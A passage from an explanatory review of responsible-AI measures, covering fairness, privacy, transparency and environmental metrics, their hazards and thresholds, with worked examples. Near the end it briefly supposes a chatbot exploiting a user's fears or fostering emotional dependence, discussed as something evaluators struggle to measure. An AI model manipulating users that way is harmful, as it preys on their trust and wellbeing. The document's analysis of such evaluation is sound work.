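Rismani and colleagues developed the codes for attributes and hazards as they read, but took the harm codes from Shelby and colleagues' five types. Two of the researchers independently coded the first 100 measures and then met to reach a consensus. They coded the other 691 collaboratively, with the lead author handling most entries and consulting the second researcher where needed. The team does not report how often the two agreed before they met, so readers cannot judge how often another coder would have chosen a different hazard. The researchers acknowledge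 that the coding is subjective and call their analysis reflexive, meaning that they treat their own interpretation as part of the method.

The results are public as the Responsible AI Measures Dataset, a spreadsheet with an interactive diagram that users can explore by principle, component or type of harm. The version in the dataset paper has 16 columns and omits attributes and hazards. The review describes 18 columns, including both, so checking the hazard codes requires the version that accompanies the review.

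### Where the measures concentrate

Fairness accounts for nearly half of the collection.

| Principle | Measures | Share of 791 | Where most of these measures are taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | Model or output (87.5%) |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | Model or output (67.7%) |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | Data or input (63.4%) |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | User-output interaction (96.4%) |
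| The other seven together | 79 | 10.0% | User-output interaction (62.0%) |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because 23 measures come under more than one principle, such as fairness and privacy. The 791 measures therefore have at least 814 principle labels between them. This overlap probably also explains why the dataset paper gives fairness as 45.0%, a difference that neither article explains. Dividing the 367 fairness measures by 815 labels instead of 791 measures gives 45.0%, and dividing by 815 also reproduces the dataset paper's figures for transparency (20.5%) and trust (10.3%). For privacy, it gives 13.7% instead of the dataset paper's 14.0%, so some counts may also have changed between the two articles. The order of the principles is the same either way.

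The overlap is much larger for components. Of the 791 measures, 57.3% concern the model, 42.6% the output, 25.4% the interaction between user and output, and 16.2% the data or input. These shares add up to 141.5% because the team could assign a measure to several components. For instance, a comparison of approval rates could count under both the output, which supplies the figures, and the model, which the evaluator wants to judge. The totals imply that at least 110 measures have more than one component code. Rismani and colleagues found that only a small subset of measures capture how one component affects another, and a measure can have several component codes without doing so.

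Few of the measures assess the full system, and most of those concern sustainability, such as total energy consumption. The collection offers evaluators little help in measuring the lender's missing appeal procedure or the hospital's missing feedback to physicians.

### A hazard measured, a harm not measured

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a component-level measurement to a harm that users experienced. In the lending example, a researcher would have to follow refused applicants at several lenders, or at one lender over several periods, to see whether the harm rises and falls with the ratio, and would also have to rule out other causes.

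The finding covers only what 257 papers contain. A researcher who proposes a measure may demonstrate it on a dataset and leave the follow-up to others, who might publish in medical or economics journals that the search did not cover. Some of the 791 measures may therefore predict harm well, but the review shows that users cannot assume this from the papers that proposed or applied them.

One measure in the collection, the HONEST score, has a name that suggests it comes close to harm. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, wanted to know how often language models complete sentences about men and women with hurtful words. They combined 28 terms for people, such as "woman" and "boys", with 15 unfinished sentences, such as "X are good at", to make 420 prompts in each of six languages. For each prompt they collected a model's most likely completions and looked for words from HurtLex, a lexicon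 of hurtful language. The score is the share of completions with a match:

HONEST = completions containing a HurtLex word ÷ (prompts × completions per prompt)

With 20 completions per prompt, a model produces 8,400 completions. The English version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scored 13.00%, or 1,092 hurtful completions. BERT-base, an older model that fills in one missing word, scored 3.55%, or about 298. Nozza and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of model to the test, because GPT-2 could write several words and a single match was enough for a completion to count as hurtful. Across all the models they tested, 4.3% of completions were hurtful, a figure that describes models of that generation and not today's chatbots.

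The score also depends on how many completions the evaluator counts. With one completion per prompt, RoBERTa-large, another English model, scored slightly worse than the smaller RoBERTa-base, at 2.62% against 2.38%. With 20 completions, it scored much better, at 3.05% against 5.74%. Someone choosing the less hurtful model would need to know how many suggestions users will see.

Matching words against a list misses some hurtful text and flags some harmless text. Nozza and colleagues found that the Italian lexicon contained *cretino*, "moron", but not the feminine *cretina*, so the test missed some insults to women. The test also counted "he is gay" as hurtful, although they accept that such a sentence is not necessarily hurtful. *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (2022) warns that HONEST can miss subtle or implicit offence, and adds a second tool that rates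 the toxicity of whole sentences. Results also depend on which words the evaluator lists. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package that includes HONEST, lets users supply their own list, and its example list has only six words.

HONEST measures a hazard, which is that a model produces hurtful text about a group of people. Even with a perfect lexicon, it would not measure harm. Nozza and colleagues did not ask readers how the completions affected them. For the text to hurt someone, a product has to use the model, a user's request has to lead to such a sentence, any filter has to let it through, and somebody has to read it.

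Exposure alone can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model scores 4% and writes 100,000 descriptions of people a day, while another scores 13% and writes 1,000. If the test prompts were typical of real use, the model with the better score would produce 4,000 hurtful descriptions a day, and the other would produce 130. Neither number would measure how many readers felt demeaned or came to believe a stereotype.

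People who use the score sometimes overlook this distinction. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, says HONEST provides "a direct signal of potential harm". *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on models for writing computer code, includes it under the heading "Measuring Harmful Generations" and concludes that the models compared produce roughly the same amount of harmful content. But a programmer who uses such a model to finish a function may never ask it to complete a sentence about what women are known for, as HONEST does.

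Rismani and colleagues attribute the problem to how evaluators apply and interpret measures, not to the measures themselves. For example, a developer could reasonably use HONEST to check whether an update has made a model more likely to insult people, but to claim that the update has harmed more people, the developer would need evidence from those people.

### What separate measurements miss

Evaluators can also measure two components correctly and still miss a hazard that arises between them. Suppose the lender's model recommends approving 50 of 100 applicants in each group, a ratio of 1.00. Loan officers accept 88% of its recommendations, which suggests they neither ignore it nor follow it blindly. But all 24 of their changes turn refusals into approvals, 20 in the first group and 4 in the second. The final approvals are 70 and 54, a ratio of 0.77, below the 0.80 rule of thumb. An evaluator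 would have to compare the officers' changes by group to find the cause.

Rismani and colleagues describe MARS-Gym as one of the few exceptions to this piecemeal approach. Santana, Brandão and colleagues (2020) built it to test systems that recommend products or services in online marketplaces, and demonstrated it with records from the hotel search site Trivago. The software replays past searches in order. For each search, the recommender proposes a hotel and receives a reward if the user chose that hotel. The results become training data for the recommender, so its earlier proposals affect what it learns. An evaluation module then calculates accuracy and fairness from the simulation.

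This design lets an evaluator examine how the data affect judgements of the model. Past records mostly contain reactions to hotels that an earlier recommender chose to show, so a new recommender can look accurate by imitating the earlier one. Santana and colleagues therefore also estimate how the new recommender would have performed if it had chosen which hotels to show. In a test on Chicago hotels, they trained one version with a correction for this bias and one without. The uncorrected version had slightly higher precision on the records (0.354 against 0.344) but slightly lower estimated performance (0.312 against 0.320).

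In MARS-Gym's fairness test, which covered 12 cities, one recommender was less likely to identify the accommodation a user had chosen if it had accessibility features. This is a hazard for travellers who need those features. The test connects the records, the model and the recommendations, which is more components than most measures connect, but it does not measure harm. Santana and colleagues did not observe whether a disabled traveller had to search longer or booked an unsuitable room. The simulated travellers also make the same choices whatever the recommender proposes, so MARS-Gym cannot show people giving up or changing their habits in response to bad recommendations.

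### How far the findings reach

Rismani and colleagues published the review in October 2025, but their database search only covered papers published up to August 2023. The review therefore omits later chatbot benchmarks, such as AILuminate, and its percentages may be a poor guide to what researchers propose now. It also concentrates on systems built for particular applications. Rismani and colleagues note that general-purpose models are harder to assess because their uses are broader and less predictable.

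The search method probably favoured some principles over others. Papers on fairness measures are likely to have "fairness" in the title or abstract, while a study of humiliating chatbot replies might not contain the word "dignity". The team could also have missed work on toxic content or physical safety that researchers did not frame as ethics. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on computing may underrepresent measures from policy and the social sciences.

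Fairness leads by enough that a good deal of this would not change its rank. If the search had missed 200 measures spread across the other principles, fairness would still have the largest share, at 37%. The concentration on models and outputs is similarly strong, at least in the computing literature. Neither result shows what developers use, because the review counts a measure used by thousands of companies the same as one that appeared in a single paper.

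The figures for types of harm are less reliable. Many measures could apply to several harms, and the team usually classified them according to the original paper's framing. The same comparison of error rates might count as allocative in a paper about loans and as quality-of-service in one about speech recognition. The number of allocative measures therefore partly reflects how many papers focused on the loss of resources or opportunities.

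The finding that nobody had traced a measurement to an experienced harm would hold for the 257 papers even if the team had assigned every measure to a different type of harm. But it does not show that nobody has ever made such a connection, least of all for the embodied systems that the review excluded. When an autonomous vehicle injures someone, for example, investigators may be able to compare the crash with the vehicle's sensor records.

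The dataset paper is not an independent check on the review, because it describes the same collection and most of the same researchers wrote it. Another team could check the review by taking a random sample of the 691 measures that the two coders did not code independently, assigning attributes, hazards and harms without seeing the existing codes, and reporting how often the two sets of codes match. To test the finding about experienced harm, the team would have to return to the original papers, because the dataset does not record whether anyone followed up with the people affected.

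## Which hazards are measured for each type of harm

Rismani and colleagues counted each of the 791 measures under its primary harm. The measures are spread unevenly across the five types of harm, and evaluators examine different components for each type.

| Type of harm | Measures | Data or input | Model | Output | User-output interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | 104 | 19.2% | 79.8% | 71.2% | 0% |
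| Allocative | 198 | 11.6% | 83.8% | 69.7% | 7.1% |
| Quality of service | 53 | 0% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 9.4% |
| Interpersonal | 231 | 31.2% | 22.5% | 7.4% | 49.4% |
| Social system | 205 | 6.3% | 52.2% | 31.2% | 33.2% |

A measure can count under several components. For quality of service, the review gives only a combined figure of 90.6% for model or output, so the separate figures here come from subtracting the other rows from the review's totals. Of the social system measures, 22 count under the full system, while none of the representational or quality-of-service measures do.

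Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms all concern unequal treatment of social groups. Together they have 355 measures, but only 19 concern what people do with a system's output or how they experience it.

### Representational harm

One hazard for representational harm is that some groups may appear in the training data too rarely or only in minor roles. One measure, person prominence, compares how prominently people from different groups appear in images. A collection with as many women as men could still show most of the women in the background.

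In a system's results, the hazard is that a group is missing or under-represented. A simple measure is the percentage of content that shows each group. If 8 of 100 pictures returned for "surgeon" show women, the value for women is 8%. Other measures, such as steerability, concern how well the output suits people's identities. Steerability is how well a language model can take on a demographic group's perspective when a prompt supplies the context. A low value means the output may be unfamiliar or irrelevant to members of that group.

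The hazard inside the model is the stereotypes it has learned. Evaluators can test for these with the *word embedding association test* (WEAT). A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The evaluator measures how similar two lists are by treating them as vectors and calculating the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

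Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model associates science with men and the arts with women. For each word, the association is its average similarity to a set of male terms minus its average similarity to a set of female terms. These similarities are invented:

| Word | Similarity to male terms | Similarity to female terms | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
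| chemistry | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| poetry | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| dance | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The evaluator then compares the two subjects:

effect size = (average for science words − average for arts words) ÷ standard deviation of all the associations

The averages are 0.15 and −0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.183, so the effect size is 0.30 ÷ 0.183, or about 1.6. A value of 0 would mean that the model's gender associations do not differ between science and the arts, but the model could still associate both with the same gender. If every word in the table became more male by 0.30, poetry and dance would also lean towards men, but the effect size would still be 1.6.

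Even a correct effect size describes only associations inside the model. A product may never use those associations, and whether effect sizes predict unequal decisions is a separate statistical question.

None of the 104 representational measures covers the interaction between user and output. This omission is serious because representational harm depends on how people see themselves or others after using a system. Shelby and colleagues cite the example of a woman who was planning a lesbian wedding and was tired of image searches that returned straight weddings. An evaluator could count the pictures of lesbian couples in her results, but could find out that the results made her feel excluded only by asking her.

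### Allocative harm

For allocative harm, most of the hazards are differences between groups in who receives benefits and who suffers from errors. Disparate impact, the ratio of approval rates in the lending example, signals that a group systematically receives fewer benefits. *Treatment equality* concerns the balance between two kinds of error. For each group, the evaluator calculates:

treatment ratio = false negatives ÷ false positives

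A lender's false negatives are refused applicants who would have repaid, and its false positives are approved applicants who default. Treatment equality requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in both groups. Suppose that among 100 applicants from each group, the lender wrongly refuses 6 in the first group and 18 in the second, and wrongly approves 12 in each. The ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, so in the second group the lender's mistakes harm the applicant more often than the lender.

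Equal ratios do not guarantee equally good treatment. If the lender wrongly refuses 2 people and wrongly approves 4 in the first group, and wrongly refuses 20 and wrongly approves 40 in the second, the ratio is 0.5 for both. Yet ten times as many people in the second group are denied loans they would have repaid. An evaluator who used only treatment equality would report no problem. To calculate the ratio, the lender must also know which refused applicants would have repaid.

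Other allocative measures concern choices that developers make earlier. Class imbalance measures gaps in how well a dataset represents different groups, which could lead to unequal decisions later. Rismani and colleagues also classify the *price of fairness* as an allocative measure. It is the increase in a model's prediction error when developers reduce a disparity. It can help developers choose between designs, but it is an odd signal of harm to applicants because it measures a drawback of the remedy.

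About 14 allocative measures concern the interaction between user and output. Most are questions about whether people understood a decision or thought it fair, such as whether they agree that they understand the process behind it. The hazard is that people believe the system's decisions are unjust or do not understand its reasoning. A refused applicant may find an unfair decision convincing or object to a fair one, so these answers cannot replace checking the decisions themselves.

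### Quality-of-service harm

Quality of service has the fewest measures and the fewest hazards. The two hazards are that a model performs worse for some groups and that its outputs are less useful and satisfying to them. Evaluators often test for the first by calculating the same accuracy measure for each group and comparing the results.

A common choice is the *F1 score*, which combines two questions about a system that flags cases: how many of its flags are correct, and how many of the true cases it finds. In counts, the formula is:

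F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed cases)

A hypothetical program flags messages from people at risk of suicide. In one group, it flags 80 of 100 people at risk and raises 20 false alarms, so its F1 score is 160 ÷ 200, or 0.80. In another, it flags 60 of 100 and raises 40 false alarms, so its F1 score is 120 ÷ 200, or 0.60. The group difference in F1 is 0.20.

F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, so two groups can have equal scores despite a dangerous disparity in missed cases. If the program finds 60 of the 100 people at risk in one group and raises 10 false alarms, its F1 score is 0.71. If it finds 90 of 100 in another group and raises 65 false alarms, the score is also 0.71, though it has missed 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second. A hospital would need to compare missed cases directly to see this difference.

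The second hazard, less useful outputs, is harder to observe. One measure compares a music service's recommendations with the user's past listening using the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If women performed half of the music a user has played but only 20% of the music recommended, the distance is about 0.23. A large distance may mean that the service has misunderstood the user. But someone who asked for something new would also get a large distance, and someone whose past listening came mostly from earlier poor recommendations would get a small one.

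The measures are narrow partly because the definition excludes systems that perform badly for everyone. But Shelby and colleagues also describe effects on the user, including feelings of alienation, extra labour and the loss of a service or benefit. A difference in F1 does not show how many times somebody had to repeat a request, or whether they gave up. Only five of the 53 measures concern the interaction, where an evaluator could observe these behaviours.

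### Interpersonal harm

The 231 interpersonal measures cover more varied hazards. Many concern privacy risks, such as someone identifying a person from a dataset or an attacker extracting sensitive information from a model. Others concern a system's influence on users, who may rely on it too much or feel they have no control over it. A smaller group concerns threats to well-being, such as exposure to offensive content or a feeling that the system treats people as less than human.

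These measures also differ in how researchers obtain them. About half are mathematical or statistical, 38.5% rely on what people report about themselves, and 12.1% rely on what people do. One behavioural measure is the shift in a person's decision threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before they make a decision. An evaluator measures the threshold first without the system and then with it. A shift shows that the system influences the user, but the evaluator still has to work out whether the new threshold is better.

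*Differential privacy* is one of the more demanding privacy protections, and its strength depends on two parameters, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). The idea is to add enough randomness to a procedure that its result reveals little about any one person. Take two datasets that differ only in one person's record. For any set of possible results, differential privacy requires that:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

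The condition must also hold with the two datasets swapped. A small ε means one record can change the probabilities only slightly. The δ term allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, so it should be close to zero.

For example, a lender might ask people whether they have ever missed a payment. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has missed a payment says yes with 75% probability, and someone who has not says yes with 25% probability. The first probability is three times the second, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is 0.

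How much would a "yes" reveal? If the lender previously thought there was a 10% chance that a person had missed a payment, the answer should raise its estimate to 25%:

(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 0.25

The lender has learned something, but the person can plausibly deny having missed a payment. With ε at 5, one probability could be about 148 times the other, and the same answer could reveal almost everything. A large ε can therefore mean that protection is too weak. Rismani and colleagues also list the opposite hazard, protection so strong that the data are no longer useful. The parameters limit what someone could learn, but they don't measure whether anyone has learned it or what happened to the person as a result.

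The main gap is *technology-facilitated violence*, in which people use technology to abuse, harass or control others. Rismani and colleagues found no measures for this subtype of interpersonal harm. For example, a test of whether outsiders can extract a woman's data would not reveal that her partner could use an app to control her car, because the partner may have every permission the software requires.

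### Social system harm

All 205 measures classified under social system harm concern either information loss or the environment. No measures are classified under cultural harm (such as a recommender weakening local culture), socio-economic harm, or political and civic harm (such as a system making it harder for citizens to take part in politics).

Of the 205, 139 come from research on transparency. These concern how well people understand a system or how accurately an explanation describes it. The hazard is that users cannot interpret a system or that a poor explanation misleads them. An evaluator can test an explanation, for example, by hiding the features it identifies as important and seeing how far the model's performance falls. If performance barely changes, those features probably mattered less than the explanation suggested.

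These measures usually describe one user's understanding or one explanation's accuracy. They do not establish an effect on society, although it is reasonable to worry that institutions will make worse decisions if nobody understands their software. The large number of social system measures is therefore weak evidence of how much attention researchers have given to society as a whole.

The environmental hazard is that AI systems consume excessive resources and produce high emissions. *Energy per sample* is one of the simplest measures:

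energy per sample = power ÷ samples processed per second

A computer that uses 300 watts and processes 60 images per second needs 5 joules per image. After an upgrade, it uses 400 watts and processes 100 images per second, so it needs 4 joules per image, 20% less than before. But if people respond to the faster service by submitting two million images a day instead of one million, daily consumption rises by 60%, from about 1.4 to 2.2 kilowatt-hours. A developer who reported only energy per image would still present the upgrade as an improvement.

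Some environmental measures avoid this problem by covering the full system. They add up energy use across several stages, and some estimate emissions using the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply. They are among the few measures in the collection that evaluators take over time. But one system's emissions are several steps removed from damage to somebody's health or home.

### How narrow the range of hazards is

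Rismani and colleagues conclude that researchers typically consider "only a narrow set of hazards" for each type of harm. They do not report how many distinct hazards they found, so the claim is qualitative. Settling it would require counting the codes in the version of the dataset that includes hazards.

The review describes roughly 22 hazards for 791 measures, counting once any hazard that it repeats under another type of harm. About four are for representational harm, four for allocative harm, two for quality of service, nine for interpersonal harm and three for social system harm. The full list of codes may well be longer, because the review describes only the most common categories.

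The number also depends on how finely someone divides the hazards. "Certain groups receive fewer benefits" can count as one hazard, though it covers loans, jobs and exposure on a music service, while the analysis of the sepsis warning system has 33 unsafe control actions for a single application. Any literature would look narrow if the codes were coarse enough. The claim is still convincing for quality of service, where almost every measure compares groups, and for social system harm, where whole subtypes have no measures. It is weaker for interpersonal harm, which includes identification, undue influence and loss of dignity.

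The origin of the measures explains much of the pattern. Of the 355 measures for representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm, 351 are labelled as fairness measures. Computing researchers usually measure fairness by comparing groups, so they tend to miss hazards that affect everyone equally or that follow from a single wrong record. Similarly, 107 of the 231 interpersonal measures come from work on privacy, and most social system measures come from work on transparency.

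Convenience probably adds to the effect. Rismani and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that evaluators often choose measures because of precedent or the tools they have. A lender already has its approvals in a database, but to learn about people who gave up trying to appeal, someone would have to find them. Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluators also tend to go straight from a broad concept to a measurement instrument. If a team never writes down what "unfair lending" includes, it has no list that would show appeals are missing.

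Searching by ethical principle may also have narrowed the range of measures the review found. A search for terms such as "coercive control" or "wrongful refusal" might have found different measures. To test this, another team could start from documented harms and search for measures of their causes, including in medicine, social work and law.

Measuring a narrow range of hazards may be reasonable if a few hazards cause most of the harm, because researchers should develop good measures for those first. But the review contains no data on how often each hazard leads to harm or how severe the harm is, so it cannot show whether researchers have chosen the right hazards.

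### Missing hazards and hazards recorded elsewhere

A hazard can appear to be missing from one type of harm only because the review records it under another. For example, the HONEST score counts hurtful completions, which closely resemble what Shelby and colleagues call demeaning a social group, a form of representational harm. But Rismani and colleagues discuss HONEST under interpersonal harm, as a measure of effects on users' well-being. The same is true of scales on which people report whether a system made them feel less than fully human. This classification is part of the reason user interaction is absent from the representational measures.

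The public diagram can make this kind of absence look larger than it is, because Rismani and colleagues included only primary harms in it and listed secondary harms in the spreadsheet. For example, the branch for representational harm omits measures that have it as their secondary type.

Other hazards have no obvious counterpart in the review. The table compares examples for representational and allocative harm, mostly from Shelby and colleagues, with the closest hazard that Rismani and colleagues describe.

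| Documented problem | Type of harm | Closest hazard in the review | Where the review records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model produces hateful text about Muslims | Representational | Exposure to harmful content | Interpersonal |
| Image searches leave out a social group | Representational | Under-representation in results | Representational |
| A classifier assigns a non-binary person a gender | Representational | None described | – |
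| A hiring system matches Black candidates with Black-owned businesses | Allocative | Fewer benefits for some groups | Allocative |
| A language model's output reduces an artist's income | Allocative | None described | – |
| A refused applicant has no way to appeal | Allocative | Users feel disempowered | Interpersonal |

Existing measures can reveal some of these problems if evaluators choose the outcome carefully. Suppose a hiring system finds jobs for 40 of 100 Black candidates and 40 of 100 white candidates, so the ratio of their success rates is 1.00. But 36 of the Black candidates' jobs are at Black-owned businesses, compared with 4 of the white candidates' jobs. Evaluators who count only jobs will miss this segregation. They can find it by also recording the type of employer and calculating the same ratio for each type.

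Shelby and colleagues include an artist's lost income as an economic loss that may occur when a language model draws on the artist's ideas without strictly violating copyright. This loss may involve no disparity between social groups, in which case comparing approval or error rates would not reveal it. Evaluators would have to measure how far the model's output substitutes for the artist's work and then follow the artist's sales.

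Measuring wrong gender classification badly could repeat the harm. An evaluator who wants to know how many women appear in a set of pictures may ask raters to judge each person's gender from their appearance. Shelby and colleagues say this practice is likely to cause harm because it treats gender as fixed and visible. The evaluator could instead ask the people pictured how they identify, but this is rarely possible with images collected from the internet.

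Missing appeals are the clearest gap in the lending example. Measures of perceived control come closest, because they record whether people feel able to influence an outcome. But an applicant may feel powerless even though an appeal procedure exists, or feel reassured by one that never changes a decision. The lender could instead measure the share of refused applicants who know how to appeal, the time an appeal takes and the share of mistaken refusals that are reversed on appeal. The first two are easy to collect, but the third would require the lender to find mistaken refusals among people who never appealed.

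These comparisons cover the hazards that Rismani and colleagues describe in their article. The codes for individual measures may still include less common ones.

### Whether newer measures fill the gaps

Researchers have published many measures since the review's search ended in August 2023. Some change how evaluators combine existing hazards. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) argue that a biased decision about surgery should count for more than a biased news summary. They tested eight language models on 12 datasets and weighted each dataset 3, 2 or 1 according to how severe they judged harm in that application to be. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health received 3, while news summaries and general chatbots received 1.

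Each model has a fairness score between 0 and 1 on each dataset. The overall score is:

HALF = 100 × sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

For example, a model that scores 0.4 on recruitment and 0.8 on news summaries has an ordinary average of 60 out of 100. Its HALF score is 100 × (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.8) ÷ 4, or 50. Because recruitment has three times the weight of news summaries, good results on news summaries do less to offset poor results on recruitment.

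Mekky and colleagues report that weighting substantially changes the ranking of models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for instance, falls from 60.3 without weights to 47.5 with them. But its 12 printed dataset scores average 48.6 without weights, so the weights lower its score by only about one point. For all eight models, the printed unweighted total matches the score on a single dataset, BBQ, which tests for stereotypes in question answering. This suggests an error in the table, so the reported change in ranking is not good evidence that the weights matter.

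HALF also does little to widen the range of hazards. Its raw measures include differences in accuracy between groups, differences in acceptance rates and F1 scores. Its datasets resemble real applications more closely than a test of word associations does, and evaluators can use its weights to think about consequences. But Mekky and colleagues assign severity to each application in advance, which they acknowledge involves judgement, and do not observe how badly anyone is affected. For example, they give translation a weight of 2, although they say that medical translation would be severe.

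Other work addresses technology-facilitated violence directly. Image-based sexual abuse includes creating or sharing intimate images of someone without their consent, and threatening to share them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes AI-generated images of this kind as a form of gender-based violence that mostly targets women and girls. Victims can suffer psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm, and some withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment. According to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), current technical prevention methods leave the models and tools used to make such images largely ungoverned.

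One proposed defence is to add changes to a photograph that people can barely see but that disrupt later attempts to edit it. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested in *BODYBENCH* whether four such defences prevent an AI model from turning pictures of clothed people into sexualised ones. To avoid abusing anyone, they used 648 synthetic images of adults, three for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four backgrounds.

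Their evaluation has three parts. *Sexualisation* combines a detector for exposed body parts, which contributes 0 or 1, with the proportion of exposed skin, for a maximum of 2. *Naturalness* is a score from a model trained on people's preferences between images, and *recognisability* measures whether software still matches the face to the original. A successful defence should produce low values on all three, but the headline score uses only sexualisation:

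DefenseScore = 1 − sexualisation ÷ 2

A DefenseScore of 1 means the software detected no sexualisation. The best defence had an average sexualisation of 0.098, which gives a score of 0.951. It achieved this only when the person protecting the photograph knew exactly which part an attacker would alter, which nobody posting a picture can know. Under more realistic conditions, the protection weakened sharply.

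The headline score can also obscure a partial benefit. One defence raised average sexualisation from 1.023 to 1.344, so the DefenseScore fell from 0.489 to 0.328. But recognisability also fell, from 0.602 to 0.104, meaning the faces were much harder for software to match. This may reduce the harm to the person shown, although friends or colleagues could still recognise her from a tattoo or the surroundings.

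Qiwei and colleagues also checked whether earlier researchers' measures would have revealed these failures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how much an image's pixels have changed, had a correlation of only −0.16 with nudity, so in a simple linear model it would account for about 3% of the variation in nudity. A defence could change many pixels and look successful while the result was still a sexualised picture of the same person. Earlier evaluators had measured damage to the image because they were working from the broad concept of "protection" and had not specified what a person needed protection from.

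BODYBENCH therefore narrows the gap for one hazard, the creation of intimate images from ordinary photographs. It cannot measure how often people share such images or use them as threats. It also tests a precaution that potential victims would have to take themselves, whereas evaluators of an image generator would need to know how often the generator accepts abusive requests. Using only synthetic subjects was the right ethical choice, but it means that nobody in the study could report being harmed, so other research would have to connect the scores to victims' experiences.

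Neither HALF nor BODYBENCH measures manipulation or emotional dependence. The closest hazards in the review are undue influence and over-reliance. As with the loan officers, a high acceptance rate is ambiguous, since a chatbot may have given a user good advice or exploited her fears. To detect manipulation, an evaluator would have to examine how the chatbot persuaded her and whether she would still agree after learning what it had left out. The number of conversations would be an ambiguous measure of emotional dependence, because someone who finds a chatbot helpful may use it as often as someone who has withdrawn from friends to talk to it. An evaluator would have to ask about the user's friendships and what happens when she tries to stop using the chatbot.

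## When a measurement counts as a hazard

Whether a measured value signals a hazard depends on how the system is used. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong. One wrong word in 20 is a nuisance to someone reading captions under a football match, but when a doctor is dictating prescriptions, the wrong word could be the dose. A hospital would therefore set a stricter criterion than a broadcaster, and the same 5% error rate would signal a hazard in the hospital but not on television.

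A developer can choose the less power-hungry of two models just by comparing their measurements, but needs a criterion for which values are unacceptable when deciding whether to stop a launch.

### Measures published without a criterion

Rismani and colleagues found an explicit criterion for only 213 of the 791 measures in their review (26.9%), and most of those were fairness measures. For the other 578, a reader can learn how to calculate the value but not which values should cause concern. Few of the papers that stated a criterion discussed what threshold would be appropriate.

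Most of the fairness criteria require parity, such as equal approval rates for two groups. Almost every system violates this requirement if it is taken literally, since 501 approvals out of 1,000 in one group and 500 out of 1,000 in another are not equal. Parity is rarely feasible or expected, as Rismani and colleagues point out, so practitioners use their own judgement or a rule of thumb to decide how much inequality to tolerate.

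Criteria for transparency can be even harder to apply. One that Rismani and colleagues found is that a good explanation should be stable. Suppose a lender's software explains each refusal by listing the five features of the application that most influenced the score. An explanation might stay the same after a 1% change in the applicant's income but change when the explanation software is run again or the model is retrained on newer data. Anyone testing for stability must first decide which of these should leave the explanation unchanged.

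The evaluator also needs a measure of similarity. A simple one is the share of the five features that stay on the list, so if four remain, the overlap is 0.80. This measure ignores their order, so an evaluator who cares which feature comes first would need a different one.

Finally, the criterion has to specify how much overlap is enough, and for how many applicants. If 90 of 100 applicants keep all five features and the other 10 keep none, the average overlap is 0.90. This meets a criterion of "at least 0.80 on average" but not one of "at least 0.80 for 95% of applicants". Very high stability is not always good either, because software that gave every applicant the same five reasons would be perfectly stable without explaining anyone's own case.

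### The 80% rule

The best-known numerical threshold in fairness research comes from US employment law. In 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover tests and other methods of choosing people for jobs. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group (EEOC, 2024). Researchers have applied the threshold to other decisions, including loans, but the Guidelines concern employment.

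Under the Guidelines, an employer can keep using a procedure that has adverse impact if it validates the procedure, for instance by showing that test scores predict job performance. A ratio below 0.80 is therefore a reason to investigate.

Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference might not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual.

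The exception for small numbers matters because the ratio does not depend on how many people the evaluator counted:

| Selected from first group | Selected from second group | Ratio | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.27 to 1.66 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.73 |

The interval shows which underlying ratios are reasonably compatible with the data. In the small sample, these range from a severe disadvantage for the second group to a large advantage. Even if an employer drew 10 names at random from the 20 candidates, the two groups would differ by at least two selections about 66% of the time. With 1,000 candidates in each group, random selection would produce a gap of 200 far less than once in a billion draws.

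In a small sample, one decision can also move the ratio across the threshold. If the employer had selected a fifth person from the second group, the ratio would have risen from 0.67 to 0.83. For small samples, the Guidelines allow agencies to consider results over a longer period or results from the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere.

The usual significance test is for any difference between the groups, so its result does not establish whether the ratio is below 0.80. For the lender that approved 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from the other, the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.93. The groups' underlying approval rates probably differ, but the true ratio could still be above 0.80.

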